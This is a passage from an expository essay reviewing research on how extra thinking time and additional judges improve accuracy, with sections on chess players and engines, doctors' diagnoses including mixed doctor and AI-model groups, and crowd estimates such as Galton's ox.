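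Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial, but Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, disagreed. The dispute was over how much experts rely on calculating ahead and how much on recognising familiar patterns, which takes little time. Gobet argued that if experts relied mainly on calculation, a more than sixfold cut in thinking time should have raised blunders by much more than 36.5%. He also pointed out that nobody had given a comparison rate for weaker players, that a few players might have made most of the blunders, and that top games are often lost through small errors that this method missed.

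Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, counted small errors as well. They compared 104 pairs of games, each pair made up of a standard game and a blitz game between the same opponents. The 20 grandmasters studied had played in both kinds of tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. They had about three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The share of moves that an engine could improve on rose from 20% in standard games to 27% in blitz, and the average size of those errors rose from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. Eighteen of the 20 players lost more pawns per move in blitz.

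We can put the two comparisons on a common footing by working out how much errors grew for each halving of time:

| Comparison | Slow games | Fast games | Cut in time | Growth in errors per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst: blunders per 1,000 moves | 5.02 | 6.85 | about 6-fold | 13% |
| Vidulich and Tsang: pawns lost per move | 0.20 | 0.38 | 24-fold | 15% |

The two studies measured different kinds of error, so the close match may be partly luck, but both suggest that grandmasters benefit from more time and that the marginal return falls quickly. If each doubling of time removes about an eighth of the errors, a player at blitz pace needs 7.5 more seconds per move to get that reduction, while a player who already has a minute and a half needs another minute and a half. This also helps settle Gobet's dispute. Grandmasters do lose accuracy when they hurry, but they keep most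 of it even after a very large cut in time.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, had reached a similar view from matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once. They judged his play only slightly weaker than in ordinary tournaments. He performed at a rating of 2,646 in these matches, against his usual 2,750. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,646 would score 35% against one rated 2,750, and Vidulich and Tsang cite critics who calculated that the lower rating would have put Kasparov around 60th in the world. When Gobet later included four more matches, the median rating was 2,682, with wide variation between matches. If playing several games at once left Kasparov with a quarter to an eighth of his usual time for each, he lost very roughly 20 to 50 points each time his thinking time was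 halved.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined whether the same people win when everyone plays fast. Players' ranking in blitz tournaments accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in their ranking by ordinary rating, and Burns concluded that differences in skill come mostly from fast processes such as recognition. But rankings only compare players with each other and don't measure how well anyone plays. The ranking could stay the same even if every player made twice as many mistakes in blitz, so Burns's result is compatible with the increase in blunders.

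In an experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position before choosing a move. Both stronger and weaker players chose better moves than the first ones they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. In the reasoning puzzles in the previous section, by contrast, many of the people who ended up right had been right at once. A chess player can find new information in the extra time by working out what the opponent would do next.

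### Both patterns in the same games

Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches between seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received another hour. Players spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40. Their average loss per move rose as they sped up, then dropped sharply when they received the extra hour and slowed down.

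Within most stages of these games, however, moves that took less than a minute were better on average than slower ones, just as in the professional games that Sunde and colleagues studied. A champion who had time to think but moved at once had usually seen the right move. The exception was moves 36 to 40, when many players were short of time and fast moves were worse. Players' fast moves were also much worse when they had five minutes or less left than when they had more time.

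Time pressure probably caused much of the rise in errors, since it would be a coincidence if the games became easier just when the extra hour arrived. Difficulty may also have contributed. The players were short of time because they had thought longer on earlier moves, perhaps because the game was difficult, and games may become simpler around move 40.

The fastest moves contained the fewest errors, but those errors were also the largest, averaging more than a pawn. Counting only how often a player misses the best move, as Sunde and colleagues did in their main analysis, can therefore understate the benefit of extra thought. However, they also found worse results for slower moves when they measured the loss in pawns. Players also think during the opponent's turn, so a reply that looks instant may be the result of several minutes' thought that the player's own clock didn't record, as Vidulich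 and Tsang point out.

*Complexity and Satisficing*, by Yuval Salant and Jörg Spenkuch, draws on about 200 million moves from online amateur games. According to Silicon Canals, extra time also improved play in these games, and masters sometimes gained more from it than less experienced players. Masters recognise more patterns, which might reduce their need for time, but they also calculate better, so they may get more out of each extra minute.

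### Do players spend their time well?

A player with a fixed amount of time for a whole game has to decide how to divide it among the moves. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied how people do this in more than 12 million games on the website Lichess. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish chose after searching only one move ahead with the move it chose after searching about 15 ahead. They measured the value of thinking in that position by how much the second move improved the player's chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search.

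In one example, capturing a pawn with the queen looks best at first but lets the opponent launch a winning attack. A deeper search finds a queen move that prevents the attack, so the extra thinking is very valuable. It has no value when the shallow and deep searches choose the same move.

Players thought longer when it could add more to their chance of winning. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points to that chance than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The link was stronger among better players, but the correlation for individual players was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

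Nobody can know beforehand exactly what a deeper search will find. Russek and colleagues therefore made a second measure, based on how uncertain the value of each possible move was, and it predicted thinking time better than the first. Players also thought longer in uncertain positions where the obvious move turned out to be best. Thinking longer was reasonable given what they knew, even though it didn't change the move.

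Players can think longer when a mistake would be serious and still spend too long on close calls, which is the waste that Oud and colleagues found. In the professional games, players spent longer when the two best moves were nearly equal, which is often when the choice between them matters least.

Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, tested whether chess players think for the right amount of time. Another second of thought is worth taking as long as the better move adds more to the chance of winning than the lost second takes away. Howard estimated the effect of losing a second by comparing how often players with different amounts of time left won from similar positions. To estimate the benefit of thinking longer, he matched moves that the same player made at the same point in games with different time limits, such as three minutes and five, from positions that an engine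 scored about equally. Differences in thinking time within these pairs come largely from the time limit, so the comparison is close to one in which thinking times are imposed on the player. More time led to better moves.

In games with limits of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, the last second spent on a move helped a player only about half as much as having one second less on the clock hurt. Howard roughly estimated that players were thinking about 40% too long, although the evidence for the five-minute games was weaker. The mistake occurred mainly among weaker players and near the end of games, when time was short. For the weakest players in the fastest games, the harm was three to six times the benefit. Howard found no sign that the strongest players misjudged their time, but his method could miss small errors.

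When a Lichess player's clock runs low, the site beeps and changes the clock's colour. Howard found that players then moved faster and made slightly larger mistakes, which is what we would expect if they had been thinking for too long. The time saved may have been worth the worse moves. A player can spend too long on a move for the good of the game, even if every extra second improves that move.

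Howard's figures also suggest that returns fall steeply. When the time limit was ten times as long, the benefit of one more second was almost a hundred times smaller, so ten extra seconds at the slower pace would help only slightly more than a tenth as much as one extra second at the faster pace. He warns that the players and positions differ between the time limits, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

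### Doubling a program's thinking time

Engines make it much easier to measure what time does, because experimenters can set their thinking time exactly, as they can with language models given longer to reason. In 2021, the computer chess site rebel13.nl ran about 20,000 games in which two leading engines played against copies of themselves with more or less time. It rated the versions with one, two, four, eight and 16 seconds per move from all the games between them:

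| Average time per move | Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Stockfish 14 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 second to 2 | +55 | +37 |
| From 2 seconds to 4 | +47 | +35 |
| From 4 seconds to 8 | +44 | +15 |
| From 8 seconds to 16 | +34 | +27 |

Komodo Dragon gained less from each successive doubling of its thinking time, and its gain per second fell much faster. The first extra second added 55 points, while the last eight seconds added 34 in total, or about four per second. Stockfish's gains were less regular, but the slowest matches had only a few hundred games, so a difference of ten points between two steps may be due to chance. Matches between copies of the same engine also tend to exaggerate how much extra time would help it against other opponents.

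The gains are much larger when an engine has very little time. In a similar experiment with an older engine, Houdini 3, letting it examine 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000 added 303 points. Going from 64,000 to 128,000 added 156, and from about two million to four million added 79. Eleven doublings took the engine from the level of a casual club player to well beyond any human, but more than half of the gain came from the first four.

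Weaker engines also gain more from the same increase in thinking time. In rebel13.nl's head-to-head matches, the old engine Fruit 2.1 gained 121, 114, 124 and 112 points over the same four doublings, so its gain per doubling hardly fell. Stockfish 11, a much stronger engine, gained 88, 81, 74 and 54. These match results differ slightly from the pooled ratings above.

### How draws compress the scale

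Part of the decline for the best engines comes from the way Elo ratings work. Most experts believe chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. As two versions of an engine approach perfect play, they draw more of their games, and a draw gives both the same score even if one played better.

Komodo Dragon's head-to-head matches show how large this effect can be. With two seconds against one, 24% of games had a winner, and the version with more time won about 81% of those. With 16 seconds against eight, only 8% of games had a winner, but the version with more time won about 92% of them. Its rating gain still fell from 52 points to 24. With so many draws, even winning every decisive game would have gained it only 28 points. (The 92% comes from only about 20 games, so the rise from 81% could be chance.)

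The side with extra time therefore still won nearly all the decisive games, but far fewer games were decisive. If only results matter, the return on extra time did shrink, since most games would have been drawn anyway. It may not have shrunk in terms of move quality, which Elo ratings don't measure. Testers can make draws rarer by starting games from positions where one side has an advantage.

The steady gains of Fruit, which drew only about 40% of its games, suggest that draws explain much of the decline for the top engines. Draws can't explain all of it, because Houdini's gain per doubling halved while it was still playing at human levels, where draws are much less common.

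### Kasparov against the World

In a famous game between one expert and a crowd, Kasparov played "the World" on a Microsoft website from June to October 1999. Anyone with an internet connection could join the World team, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries did. Each side had a day for each move, and the World played whichever move got the most votes. The game was close for most of its length, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

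The crowd drew on shared advice and analysis rather than voting independently. Four strong young players recommended moves on the website, and voters discussed the options on a public forum, often using engines. One of the four, Irina Krush, was 15 and had already won the US women's championship. She worked with other strong players to organise the analysis, and for long stretches the voters followed her advice. Kasparov later acknowledged that he had been reading the forum, so he knew a good deal about the other side's plans.

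The World played far better than its typical member could have. But when thousands of people follow the same recommendation, they all repeat any error in it, so the effective number of independent judges may be close to the number of good analysts. We can't tell how much the voting itself contributed, because nobody organised a second game in which Krush and her collaborators played without the voters, or the voters without them. Both sides also had far more time than in an ordinary game, so we can't separate the effect of more people from the effect of more time.

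The result is also weak evidence about which side was stronger. If the World had been as good as Kasparov and half of such games ended in draws, he would have won one game in four. His win does show that tens of thousands of people with advisers, engines and a day per move could lose to one expert with the same time. Finding out how often that would happen would take many more games.

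## Medical diagnosis: slower doctors and more doctors

A patient with a puzzling illness can ask the doctor to think again or go to a second doctor. Researchers have tested both options using similar short written cases, which give a patient's history, symptoms and test results and have a known diagnosis. Many of the doctors were residents, who have qualified but are still training in a specialty. A second opinion has improved accuracy a good deal, but extra thinking has usually helped little.

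### Telling doctors to slow down

Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) found, in *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, that quicker diagnoses tended to be the right ones. They recruited 75 Canadian medical graduates straight after a licensing exam and gave them 25 cases of varying difficulty. Response time and accuracy had a correlation of −0.54. Medical teachers often blame wrong diagnoses on haste, saying that a doctor seizes on the first disease that comes to mind and doesn't stop to check it. If that were so, quick diagnoses should have been wrong more often than slow ones.

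The graduates chose how long to take, as chess players do, and hard cases take longer. But the pattern also held among graduates reading the same case, in 23 of the 25 cases, and it remained after adjusting for exam scores. The general difficulty of a case can't explain that. More likely, the same case is easy for one doctor and hard for another. In 19 of the 25 cases, graduates with more experience of the disease were more accurate.

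Fast doctors might also just be better doctors, so Staal and colleagues (2021) compared each doctor's right answers with the same doctor's wrong ones. The 117 residents, in the Netherlands and the United States, spent about 14 seconds less on the cases they got right. The researchers doubted that difficulty could fully explain this, because the residents were poor judges of their own accuracy. However, the residents rated the cases they got wrong as more complex and felt less sure of them, as we would expect if those cases were harder for them.

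Norman, Sherbino and Dore (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, came closer to testing the effect of time. They told one group of residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and another to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took about 30% longer per case (89 seconds against 69) and was right 45.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the quick group.

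This trial didn't assign residents to the two instructions at random, because the quick group took part in 2010 and the careful group in 2011. If the 2011 residents were slightly weaker, that could have hidden a benefit from taking care. With about 100 residents in each group, the trial could also have missed a true benefit of three or four points, which is more than reflection added on the statistical problems in Lawson and colleagues' study. But Ilgen and colleagues also found no benefit from a more demanding instruction. Doctors and students who had to summarise each case and list alternatives before choosing a diagnosis were no more accurate than those who went with their first impression.

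### Taking a second look

Doctors might do better if they give an answer first and then reconsider it. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 cases quickly and then reconsider every one. The residents spent 97 seconds per case on the first pass and 17 on the second, and changed 8% of their diagnoses. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322 out of 745. The first pass produced one fully correct diagnosis for about every four minutes of work, while the second added one for about every 16 minutes.

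The residents had some idea which of their diagnoses were wrong, since the ones they changed had scored only about half as well as the ones they kept. But they kept 82% of their completely wrong diagnoses.

A longer second look at difficult cases helped more. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested 167 physicians in Bern who had just sat the Swiss specialist exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight hard cases as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, then went back to each for nearly two minutes. Their average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, where 1 is a correct diagnosis and 0.5 a partly correct one. On the second look, some had to write down findings that supported their first diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both, while others just reread the case. No version was clearly better.

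The physicians were told to be quick with their first answers, so the second look may partly have recovered accuracy lost to haste, as it did for the people who answered statistical problems twice. They can't have hurried much, though, because the first answer took them almost two and a half minutes on average. Those who took longer over it were slightly more accurate, the reverse of what Sherbino and colleagues found.

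Mamede and colleagues suggest that the experiments that found no benefit asked doctors to be careful from the start, whereas returning to a written diagnosis makes a doctor look for mistakes in it. In earlier experiments, doctors spent five to seven minutes per case weighing the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses, and their accuracy on complex cases improved by 40% or more. The researchers consider that procedure too slow for everyday practice.

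Time pressure can do more harm than extra time does good. ALQahtani and colleagues randomly divided 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia into two groups and kept telling one group that it was behind schedule. That group took 96 seconds per case, compared with 152 for the other group, and its average score was 0.33, compared with 0.51. With so few residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The warnings may also have made the residents anxious. Even the hurried group took longer per case than the careful residents in Norman's trial, though the cases were different.

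*Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* reports an experiment on a few dozen emergency physicians. Time pressure made them faster but had no statistically significant effect on whether they considered the right diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect.

### Why missing knowledge fits the evidence

Most of this pattern would appear if doctors lacked the knowledge to solve some cases. A resident with 20 cases might recognise the disease in nine, be able to work out one more if she kept at it, and not know enough to diagnose the other ten. She would get the nine right quickly, then spend longer on the other eleven and get them wrong. Her slow diagnoses would look far worse than her fast ones, yet slowing down could gain her only one case. Severe hurry could lose her more than that, because she might misread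 cases she would otherwise have recognised.

If this account is right, reflection should help most on cases just within a doctor's reach, where the diffusion model has a weak pull towards the right answer. In an earlier experiment by Mamede and colleagues, structured reflection helped residents on complex cases but not on simple ones, which they could solve anyway. It helped medical students on simple cases but not on complex ones. The Saudi researchers likewise found that time pressure mattered only when the cases were not too difficult and the residents had intermediate expertise, although they found this by searching their data afterwards.

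Reminding doctors of possible diseases also seems to work better than reminding them to think well. In one experiment, doctors' accuracy improved when they used a checklist of 25 diseases that might explain the case. A checklist of questions about their own reasoning, such as whether they had considered the flaws of mental shortcuts, brought no significant benefit.

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* that diagnostic errors come from lack of access to the right knowledge, not from faulty processing. That probably goes too far, since a second look corrected some errors in Bern without giving anyone new facts. Two of the four researchers, Norman and Sherbino, also ran several of the experiments in question.

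Reviews of real mistakes seem to suggest that doctors should think longer, but reviewers know how each case ended, which may bias their judgment. Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors and linked about 68% of them to faulty thinking, most often to stopping too soon. Zwaan and colleagues asked experts to look for biases in written accounts of how doctors had reached a diagnosis. The experts found twice as many biases when the account ended with the diagnosis proving wrong, although the reasoning was the same, and they hardly ever agreed on which biases were present.

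Doctors in most of these experiments couldn't order another test or look anything up, so the results apply mainly to thinking longer about the same facts. In a clinic, a doctor with extra time can gather new facts or ask a colleague, who may know something the first doctor doesn't.

### What each added doctor contributes

The Human Diagnosis Project is an online platform where doctors and medical students write teaching cases and diagnose each other's. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 of these cases, each diagnosed independently by at least ten people. The study formed groups of two to nine from these answers, so the members of a group never met.

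Each person had entered a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A first choice earned one point, a second choice half a point, a third choice a third of a point, and so on, and the researchers added up each diagnosis's points across the group. Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while another lists the clot and then heart failure. The clot gets one and a half points, pneumonia one, and heart failure a half. A group counted as right if the case author's diagnosis was among the top three on its merged list, and an individual counted as right if it was among their own top three.

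| Group size | Accuracy | Gain over one person (points) | Gain per person added since the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | – | – |
| 2 | 75% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 80% | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 86% | 23.0 | 1.3 |

The second person added more than the next seven together. Accuracy was still rising at nine, where the data stop.

Some of that first jump may come from the scoring. People on the platform can enter a single diagnosis, so two people can name two diseases between them, which gives them an extra chance of being right. The strictest rule removes this advantage by taking one diagnosis from each person and counting only the group's top choice. Under that rule, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points. But a pair would gain nothing if ties were broken at random, because whenever the two disagreed, each person's diagnosis would be equally likely to be chosen.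 So a second opinion helps mainly by adding another disease to consider.

That benefit depends on whether doctors can investigate the suggestions. They can often check a diagnosis once somebody has thought of it, as when a scan confirms a clot. A top-three score is therefore close to a measure of coverage, the share of cases on which at least one attempt is right, whether or not anyone picks it out. If nobody can run the test, a better guide is the stricter score, which counts only the first diagnosis on the merged list. By that score, groups of nine were right 70.3% of the time.

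The physicians in Bern spent about 75% longer on each case and gained about four points. A second doctor roughly doubles the total working time, and adding one brought a gain of 12.5 points. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the cases and scoring differed.

A group of non-specialists could diagnose more accurately than a specialist. On 166 cases, specialists diagnosing diseases in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of doctors from other fields were right 77.7%. Only 54 specialists took part, and the longer merged lists may again have helped the pairs.

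### Errors that colleagues share

Doctors learn from similar textbooks and read the same notes, so a group of them is equivalent to a smaller number of independent judges. *Tool and Trainer* (2025) measured this effect in a cancer-diagnosis task. People working without AI help were right 67.8% of the time. When their answers were combined by majority vote in committees, the committees were right 70.5% of the time, but would have reached 75.6% if members' errors had been independent. The committees got about a third of the improvement that independent judges would have brought.

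Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, tested pooling the diagnoses of British general practitioners, who see patients before anyone has narrowed down the problem. In one dataset, 260 doctors each diagnosed nine written cases. In the other, 30 doctors each saw 12 actors playing patients and chose what to ask and which tests to order. Each doctor gave one final diagnosis, so longer lists of diagnoses couldn't explain any gain from pooling.

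The researchers formed groups of three to nine doctors and compared ways of choosing each group's diagnosis. Taking the most common answer clearly beat the average doctor, by a margin that increased with group size. Following the most confident member helped only slightly with the written cases and not at all with the actors, where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Following the most experienced member generally made the results worse.

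Pooling didn't help on every case. It can't when most doctors make the same mistake, as on the misleading questions in Galesic's work.

Some of the doctors also used software that suggested diseases to fit the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Blanchard and colleagues got the best results by showing doctors these suggestions early and taking their most common answer. Pooling lets the group use knowledge that only some members have, and the software can suggest diseases they might all overlook.

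The online teaching cases probably make pooling look better than it would be in a hospital. People write up cases because they are instructive, so routine illnesses are scarce, and a second opinion adds little when the first doctor is almost sure to be right. Each case also comes with the relevant findings already collected, whereas a doctor seeing a patient can ask the wrong questions. Nearly 80% of participants in the study by Barnett and colleagues were trainees or students. The researchers didn't measure whether the better diagnoses would have led to better treatment.

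Pooling also requires work to match equivalent diagnoses, since one doctor may write "heart attack" and another "myocardial infarction". Barnett's team had one of its doctors mark every answer by hand. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, automated the matching and found that pooling still raised accuracy substantially on 1,333 cases.

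### Mixed groups of doctors and AI models

If doctors share errors because they share training, a judge with a different background should improve a group's accuracy more than another doctor would. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models. The study used 2,133 cases from the same platform, 40,762 physician diagnoses, and five models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2. Much stronger models have since replaced all five.

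Each model gave its five most likely diagnoses. The researchers again weighted each diagnosis by one divided by its rank, and also gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate on a separate set of cases. Four of the five models beat the average physician, and the five combined beat 85% of physicians. Groups that mixed physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, and even the model that was less accurate than the average physician usually helped a little.

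Mixed groups did best because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. In those cases, a single physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, most often in first place. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were also less likely to name the same wrong disease than two models were. Wrong answers therefore scattered, while right ones collected points from both sides. (Errors that AI models share with each other are the subject of a later section.)

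But the errors of physicians and models were correlated. Physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in only 30% to 38% of those a model had missed, so many of the same cases were hard for both. Models also added less as the human group grew. A model supplied the right diagnosis in 31% to 51% of the cases a single physician missed, but in only 17% to 32% of those a group of five missed. Zöller and colleagues add that, because of how the cases were selected, the gains they found are probably an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

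In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, says the aim is to use AI to complement people, not replace them. However, in trials where doctors consulted a model themselves, the combination didn't beat the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76% and those with ordinary resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary resources.

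A redesigned procedure worked better in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference from the joint scores was not significant, but there is no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's score.

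One possible reason is that these doctors made the final decision and could overrule the model when it was right, whereas Zöller's formula weighted each source by its record. The model's strength also matters, as the best model in Zöller's data gained the least from adding physicians. A much better model would leave physicians fewer errors to correct, and they would improve the joint answer only if they knew the right diagnosis in some of the cases it missed.

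## Estimating quantities: averages, second guesses and small debates

Estimates of quantities are the most direct test of the theory about noise and shared error, because researchers can average them. To pool diagnoses such as pneumonia and heart failure, they have to count votes or points instead.

### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, England, could pay sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and studied the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), Galton reported that the median guess (the middle one when all are put in order) was 1,207 pounds. He gave the true weight as 1,198 pounds, so the median was less than 1% too high.

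Galton had made some small copying errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to his worksheets and found that the mean guess equaled the ox's weight, 1,197 pounds, and the median guess was 1,208 pounds.

Most individuals did much worse. A quarter of the guesses were below 1,162 pounds and another quarter were above 1,236. But *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* wrongly reports that the median beat every individual. One entrant guessed 1,197, and Galton's table implies that about one in nine came closer than the median. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that a median is always closer to the truth than the half of the crowd on the far side of it, so beating half the entrants would have proved nothing.

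The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If they had been independent and had no shared error, their mean would typically have missed by about two pounds, so the exact hit was only slightly lucky. It was luckier that this crowd had almost no shared error. One reason may be that many entrants knew cattle. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority were butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of animals for a living. Galton preferred the median, and published the mean only after a reader asked about it.

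Much larger crowds have done far worse in similar competitions. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed a contest that a Dutch casino chain ran at the end of three successive years. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, and the closest guess won €100,000.

| Year | Guesses | True number | Mean | Geometric mean |
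|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 369,260 | 12,564 | 74,936 | 10,168 |
| 2014 | 388,352 | 23,363 | 104,209 | 15,986 |
| 2015 | 407,622 | 22,186 | 224,278 | 41,278 |

Some guesses were enormous, and they pulled the mean so high that 86% to 90% of individual guesses were closer to the truth. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, gives huge guesses less weight. It was closer than 90% of individual guesses in 2013 and 84% in 2014, but only about half in 2015, when it was 86% too high. Averaging so many guesses removes almost all the noise, so the remaining error is nearly all shared.

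The right way to combine estimates therefore depends on how they are spread. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) concludes that the median does better overall than the mean, although the mean was closer for Galton's ox. Nash (2017), in *Sequential sampling, magnitude estimation, and the wisdom of crowds*, found that a lopsided spread can indicate that a crowd of independent people is wrong, and used the shape of the spread to correct the crowd's answer.

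### How many judges are enough

In 1978, Robin Hogarth asked how many experts someone should consult when the experts' opinions are correlated. We can use his formula, which Broomell and Budescu reproduce, to work out how many experts it takes to reach 95% of the correlation with the outcome that an unlimited panel would have:

| Correlation between experts' opinions | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 |
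| 0.6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 22 |

If experts' opinions correlate at 0.6 or more, seven or fewer experts are enough. The formula measures how well the average tracks the outcome, so it doesn't capture any constant bias the experts share.

### Choosing a few good judges

A plain average gives the worst judge as much weight as the best, but following only the best judge is risky because past accuracy may not last. In early 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sung Won Sohn had been the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

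A compromise is to rank the judges by past accuracy and average the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people, and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists. The table gives each method's error as a percentage of the average judge's error. The figures for the top few are averages over groups of two to ten judges.

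| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economists' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Top judge on the latest result | 88% | 85% |
| Top judge on the whole record | 75% | 90% |
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Average of the top few on the latest result | 66% | 74% |
| Average of the top few on the whole record | 58% | 76% |

Averaging the top few judges clearly beat following the top judge. Its advantage over averaging everyone was small, and was statistically significant only for economists ranked on their latest result. In the laboratory data, when the ranking used only one earlier answer, five judges were needed to match the whole crowd, and no small group beat it. When the ranking used the full record, two judges were enough to match the crowd, and seven beat it.

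*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), by the same researchers, used simulations and 90 data sets and found that five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate estimates in a wide range of settings. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll says the method is meant for choosing from a pool of perhaps 30 to 100 people. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, examined fantasy soccer, in which millions of people predict which professional players will do well. It found that small groups chosen in advance on past performance beat the larger crowd.

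Whether the best few judges beat the whole crowd depends on how much error the judges share. Suppose five of 50 judges typically miss by 10 units and the other 45 by 20. If their errors are independent, the average of the best five typically misses by 4.5 units and the average of all 50 by only 2.7, so even the weaker judges are worth including. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the best five miss by 6.6 and the whole crowd by 10.7, because averaging leaves the shared error, which is larger among the weaker judges.

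In the same example, if misleading records lead us to pick five of the weaker judges, their average misses by 13.3, which is worse than averaging everyone. Choosing judges by their records fails when there are too few past results to separate skill from luck, or when the judges hardly differ in skill.

People also tend to choose too few judges. Mannes and colleagues gave 80 students the records of 11 economists who had forecast an interest rate over 24 half-year periods, and paid the students for accuracy. Half of the students could choose any number of economists, and their most common choice was two. Always averaging the forecasts of the two economists who had done best in the previous period would have given an average error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for all 11, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. Only 16 of the 80 students beat the plain average of all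 11.

However, a single expert can be much more accurate than an average distorted by a few extreme errors. In the 40 expert panels that Cooke studied, averaging the experts' forecasts gave a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value, because a few forecasts of very small quantities were far off. The expert in each panel whose stated uncertainty best matched the outcomes had a mean error of 6.3 times the true value. Cooke picked those experts using the same questions on which he scored them, which biases the comparison in their favor. Combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty, instead of their single best guesses, also avoided the enormous errors.

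### More guesses from one person

Someone with nobody to ask can guess again and average the two answers. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes Vul and Pashler's 2008 test of this. People answered eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, had to give a second, different answer to each. The average of a person's two answers was more accurate than a single answer. Another group gave their second answers three weeks later, and averaging helped them more, presumably because they had forgotten some of their original reasoning.

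In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig proposed a way to get different reasoning without the wait. They told people to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. This increased the benefit of averaging the two estimates. In a review of such research, Herzog (2014) called the evidence somewhat mixed for questions where nothing obvious limits the range of reasonable answers. A percentage has to lie between 0 and 100, for example, but a guess at a population could be almost any size.

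People can also make the second guess from someone else's point of view. In *On an effective and efficient method*, averaging the two guesses improved accuracy for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. But these averages were no more accurate than the average of two different people's own estimates.

The casino contest gives the best measure of how much a second guess from the same person helps compared with a guess from someone else, because about 60,000 people a year entered more than once. Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated how many different people's guesses, averaged together, would be as accurate as the average of one person's guesses. They used the logarithms of the guesses so that the enormous ones wouldn't dominate.

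| Guesses by one person | Number of different people's guesses with the same accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
| No limit | 1.6 to 2.1 |

So even unlimited guessing by one person helps only about as much as asking one other person. Part of that benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. Without the learning, the figure in the last row falls to between 1.5 and 1.6.

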